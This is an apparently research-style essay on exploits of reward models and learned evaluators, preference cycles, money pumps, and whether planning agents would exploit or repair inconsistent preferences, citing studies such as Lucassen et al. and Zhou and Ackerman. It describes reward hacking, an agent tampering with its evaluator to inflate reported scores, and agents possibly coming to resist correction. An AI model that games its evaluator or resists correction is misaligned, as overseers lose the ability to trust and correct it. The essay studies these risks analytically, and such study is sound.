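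I think the better default assumption is that training has only patched known exploits when a new attack differs in kind from those in training, though some general improvement is likely when the attack is similar. Patching could still be enough if developers had sufficiently varied attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and that in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. They suggest looking for ways to find varied attacks with less computing power. Variety matters more than number, since Adv-RM's policies got worse when training used more than about a thousand similar exploits.

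### How a patch can reduce coherence

A patch can correct an error while making the preferences less coherent. Suppose a reward model scores an exploit 9 in either of two wordings and a good answer 5. These scores are wrong but consistent. If training lowers the score of one wording to 1 and leaves the other at 9, the model makes fewer errors, but it now ranks the same content both above and below the good answer. An agent that acted on these scores could become vulnerable to the redescription pump.

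Training against a known exploit can also make a pairwise judge's preferences cyclic. Suppose the judge prefers an exploit to a good answer, the good answer to a mediocre one, and the exploit to the mediocre one. These preferences are transitive. Developers then train it to prefer the mediocre answer to the exploit. If its other two preferences don't change, the judge now prefers the mediocre answer to the exploit, the exploit to the good answer, and the good answer to the mediocre one.

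Counting cycles before and after adversarial training would therefore be a good test of the patching hypothesis. Bukharin, Tamber, Beigi and their colleagues didn't do this because the reward models they were retraining or guarding have no cycles to count. They also didn't measure how much a dealer could extract from an agent that acted on the scores. Dragonevskiy measured guaranteed profits before and after training a model against a bettor. The profits fell, even for a pattern that the bettor had never used, but the bets were on the model's probabilities rather than its preferences.

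A fair count of cycles would have to control for position bias and for how decisive the judge is, because training could change their number by changing either one.

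## Whether an agent would exploit or repair its own inconsistent preferences

In ordinary training, the policy and the reward model are separate networks, and exploits come from optimising the policy against the reward model. An agent that plans ahead may contain both parts itself, with a planner that proposes plans and predicts their results and a learned evaluator that scores them. If the evaluator has exploits, the agent's planning might find them. The agent might also notice that its preferences are inconsistent and change them.

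### Planning as an attack on the evaluator

Suppose a program plans trips by listing itineraries, predicting how each would go, and picking the one its evaluator scores highest. Considering more itineraries improves the best ordinary option, but it also makes the program more likely to include one that the evaluator badly overrates. As in the earlier example of rare large errors, suppose that quality is normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that the evaluator scores every itinerary correctly except one in 100,000, which has quality 0 but scores 10.

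| Plans considered | Chance of picking an overrated plan | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Statisticians call the general effect the *optimizer's curse*: whoever picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick an overestimate.

Some alignment researchers conclude that no evaluator can safely guide a powerful planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan, since the evaluator would have to be right about every plan the planner could think of. Better judges don't obviously help, because even a group of wise people who studied each plan for thousands of years might come across one containing a message that confused them. Simple goals don't obviously help either, because an evaluator that only has to count diamonds can also be fooled.

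Planning can correct an evaluator's errors as well as find them. The Go program that Tseng and colleagues had defended in nine rounds lost less often to a new attacker when it searched more positions per move. A deeper search can reach positions that the evaluator judges correctly. But Go has exact rules, so the program never mispredicts what a move does to the board. A trip planner has to learn how the world works, and its predictions may be wrong in the same situations as its scores.

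### Which plans an agent considers

One reply is that real planners don't consider every possible plan. They draw a few candidates from a model of sensible plans, which rarely produces anything bizarre. Similarly, if someone uses an image generator to make 10,000 pictures of faces and keeps the five that a face detector scores highest, those five will almost certainly still be faces. But changing pixels one by one to raise the detector's score could produce a picture that looks like noise.

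This gives less protection when exploits are more common among ordinary proposals. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found was so improbable under a chat model that an agent sampling from that model would in practice never generate it, but the bare heading that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judge was a normal way to begin an answer.

Planners also rarely stop at one round of proposals. An agent that revises a plan 20 times, keeping the best of 1,000 revisions each time, may apply as much selection as picking the best of $10^{60}$ plans at once. If the evaluator's scores train the part of the agent that proposes plans, this is ordinary policy training, and the exploits already seen there can arise here too.

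Defenders of the reply point out that training reinforces only what an agent has actually done, so an agent that never reached an exploit has no habit of looking for one. Critics answer that a capable planner is useful because it thinks of things it has never done, and that these can include exploits.

### Caring about the trip or about the score

A second reply is that an agent can act on its values without trying to get a high score from its evaluator. The trip planner has three options.

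| Plan | Predicted result | Evaluator's score for that result now | Score the evaluator would report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a direct flight | Good trip | 8 | 8 |
| Tamper with the evaluator | No trip | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Book a strange itinerary | Bad trip that the evaluator overrates | 50 | 50 |

If the agent uses its current scoring to judge the outcomes it expects, it has no reason to tamper, because tampering doesn't produce a trip. Tampering is the best plan for an agent whose goal is a high reported score. Either agent would book the strange itinerary if it came across it, so making trips the goal protects only against tampering.

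Supporters of this view therefore add that the agent can decide how to plan. If it knows roughly what the first table shows, it can predict that searching a million itineraries will probably end in a bad trip. The evaluator gives the plain description "a bad trip" a low score, so the agent stops searching at around 10,000. People do something similar when they avoid salespeople because they know they are easily persuaded. This works only if the agent knows that its evaluator is unreliable and roughly where, and if the evaluator judges the plain description correctly.

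An agent can guard only against what it recognises as a mistake. Suppose the developers wanted pleasant trips, but the evaluator learned to value trips that look good in photographs. The developers would see a miserable but photogenic holiday as an exploit, while the agent would see it as a success. Reflection won't remove the problem, and may make the agent better at planning such holidays. So the developers need either an evaluator that the planner can't exploit or an agent with nearly the right values, and the arguments, which rest mostly on thought experiments, don't establish which is easier to build.

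The role of incentives is less speculative. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a main system is more likely to exploit a learned helper if the helper supplies its training signal or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. The likelihood also depends on how much computing power is available to find an exploit. An evaluator that chooses an agent's plans is close to the worst case unless something limits the search.

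### Reasons to become consistent

Whether an agent has its own reason to repair its evaluator depends on the fault. If the evaluator consistently overrates photogenic trips, repairing it would lead the agent to choose trips it now considers worse, so the agent has a reason to resist. If the evaluator gives two descriptions of the same seat different scores, an agent that recognises them as the same seat has evidence of a fault without consulting anyone else. The same is true of an agent that notices a cycle in its choices.

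Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that such inconsistencies create real pressure towards coherence. Although any behaviour fits some utility function, this pressure can still make some behaviours less likely. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership, and money, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, so it ends up giving money away for nothing. Since it also prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change its policy, most naturally by making its preferences more consistent.

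Pressure to repair inconsistent preferences can also come from the people who build or own the agent. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay \$13 for a red ball, and whose assistant then buys one for \$15 because it values red balls differently on Tuesdays. The owner would want to fix this inconsistency whether or not the assistant did.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressures towards coherence are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet many people still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, which involves a pair of choices between lotteries. Grace guesses that these pressures also make agents somewhat more likely to pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and so at least weakly increase risk.

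The pressure towards consistency also doesn't determine what the agent will end up wanting. An agent can break a cycle among A, B and C by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each choice leaves it with a different favourite. Grace accepts that there may be no right way to break the cycle and that the result will depend on how the agent is built. Developers who rely on an agent to repair its own preferences could therefore get a consistent agent with the wrong favourite.

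### Whether an incoherent agent loses by its own standards

More basically, an inconsistent agent may have no reason to want to change. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and \$1 in some comparisons, and between an apple and \$2 in others. It can buy an apple for \$2 and sell it for \$1 without making a trade that it considers bad. By those comparisons, it could lose any amount of money by repeating the trades and be no worse off, or gain any amount by reversing them and be no better off. An observer who counts the lost dollar as a harm is treating the agent's preference for money as real and its views about apples as the mistake, but nothing in the preferences themselves justifies that choice.

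Grace acknowledges a version of this problem. If any inconsistency lets an agent value anything at any price, then all incoherent agents are equally incoherent, much as any contradiction in logic implies every statement. Grace doubts that this predicts how creatures with incoherent preferences behave, and leaves open whether such a creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

In practice, an agent doesn't chain together every comparison it could make, so an inconsistency about apples may never affect its choice of flights. An agent's choices can therefore be locally incoherent, as a reward model's scores can. The doubt is also weaker for the booking agent that paid repeatedly for a better description of its seat, because that agent ended each round worse off by a single standard that it used throughout. The doubt doesn't affect the owner's reason to fix the agent, which is to keep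 the money. For software that spends other people's money, pressure from owners therefore seems a firmer basis for predicting repair than the agent's own reasons.

### Asking models about their cycles

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues asked two early language models whether they wanted to remove cycles from their own choices. The researchers were concerned about agents that re-examine their plans. An agent that is good at long tasks has to notice when an approach is failing and go back to the goal behind it. If a well-behaved agent applies the same habit to its highest goals and rejects them, it could suddenly become misaligned.

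The test used Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck. Given a game situation and six random cards, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose which card to add from each possible pair. The researchers then found all the cycles in these preferences, showed each model a cycle, and asked whether it would change its preferences to remove the cycle. They phrased the question three ways, each with one version about keeping the cycle and one about removing it, so a model that always said yes would contradict itself.

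Across 50 sets of cards, GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, it also chose to remove the cycle every time under all six wordings. Ignorance of the game probably doesn't explain the cycles, since both models nearly always chose the strictly better card when there was one.

Counting cycles exaggerates differences in consistency. If a model ranks six cards consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one choice creates 15 cycles. Lucassen and colleagues considered counting the fewest choices that would have to change to remove every cycle, but reported that they couldn't compute this, although six cards have only 720 possible orders to check. They also asked about each pair twice. If the second question reversed the order of the cards, a model that always picked the first card would produce 409 cycles even if it had no preference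 among them.

GPT-4 endorsed consistency when someone pointed out a cycle, but the experiment ended with its answer, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would look for cycles unprompted or make consistent choices later. Removing a cycle is also the textbook advice, which a model could repeat without caring about the cards. Lucassen and colleagues call the results very preliminary. They say the trend could mean that more capable models are approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct them, or that these models are on the way to resisting correction.

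### Stated preferences that don't affect behaviour

A model's stated preferences may have little influence on what it does, even when they are consistent. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). The models first chose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, or adopting different policies. A single utility scale for each model and type of outcome predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

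The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Three language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. If the preferences worked as incentives, a model should have written better when its favourite outcomes were at stake.

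| Comparison | How often the first text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Asking the models to make an effort raised essay quality by about 1.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The prospect of a preferred outcome raised it by about 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect was no larger when the outcomes were further apart on a model's preference scale. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better essays than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing didn't change the result.

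The last two rows of the table help to interpret the first. Models responded to their instructions and wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the promised outcomes. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful outcomes. Training may also teach models to do good work whatever the reward, in which case a preference could affect other behaviour without affecting the quality of a translation. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their advice on donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

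This matters for money pumps because a pump works only if the agent gives something up to get A, and an agent can say "I prefer A to B" without doing so. Suppose a model's stated preferences form a cycle, and their strength implies that it would pay up to $g$ for each of the three swaps. If its actions give those preferences only a fraction $w$ of their stated weight, a dealer can take at most $3wg$ per round. With $w=0$, the model might keep agreeing to free swaps, but it would refuse to pay for any, so the dealer would earn nothing. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that researchers can't infer $w$ from stated choices. It doesn't show that $w$ is zero in trades, because they measured effort in writing rather than willingness to pay, and the preferences they measured were coherent.

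Software around the model can also set $w$. Suppose a booking program asks a model which of two flights it prefers and automatically buys that flight at any price up to a fixed limit. A dealer could then money-pump the program even if the model's preferences influenced nothing else it did.
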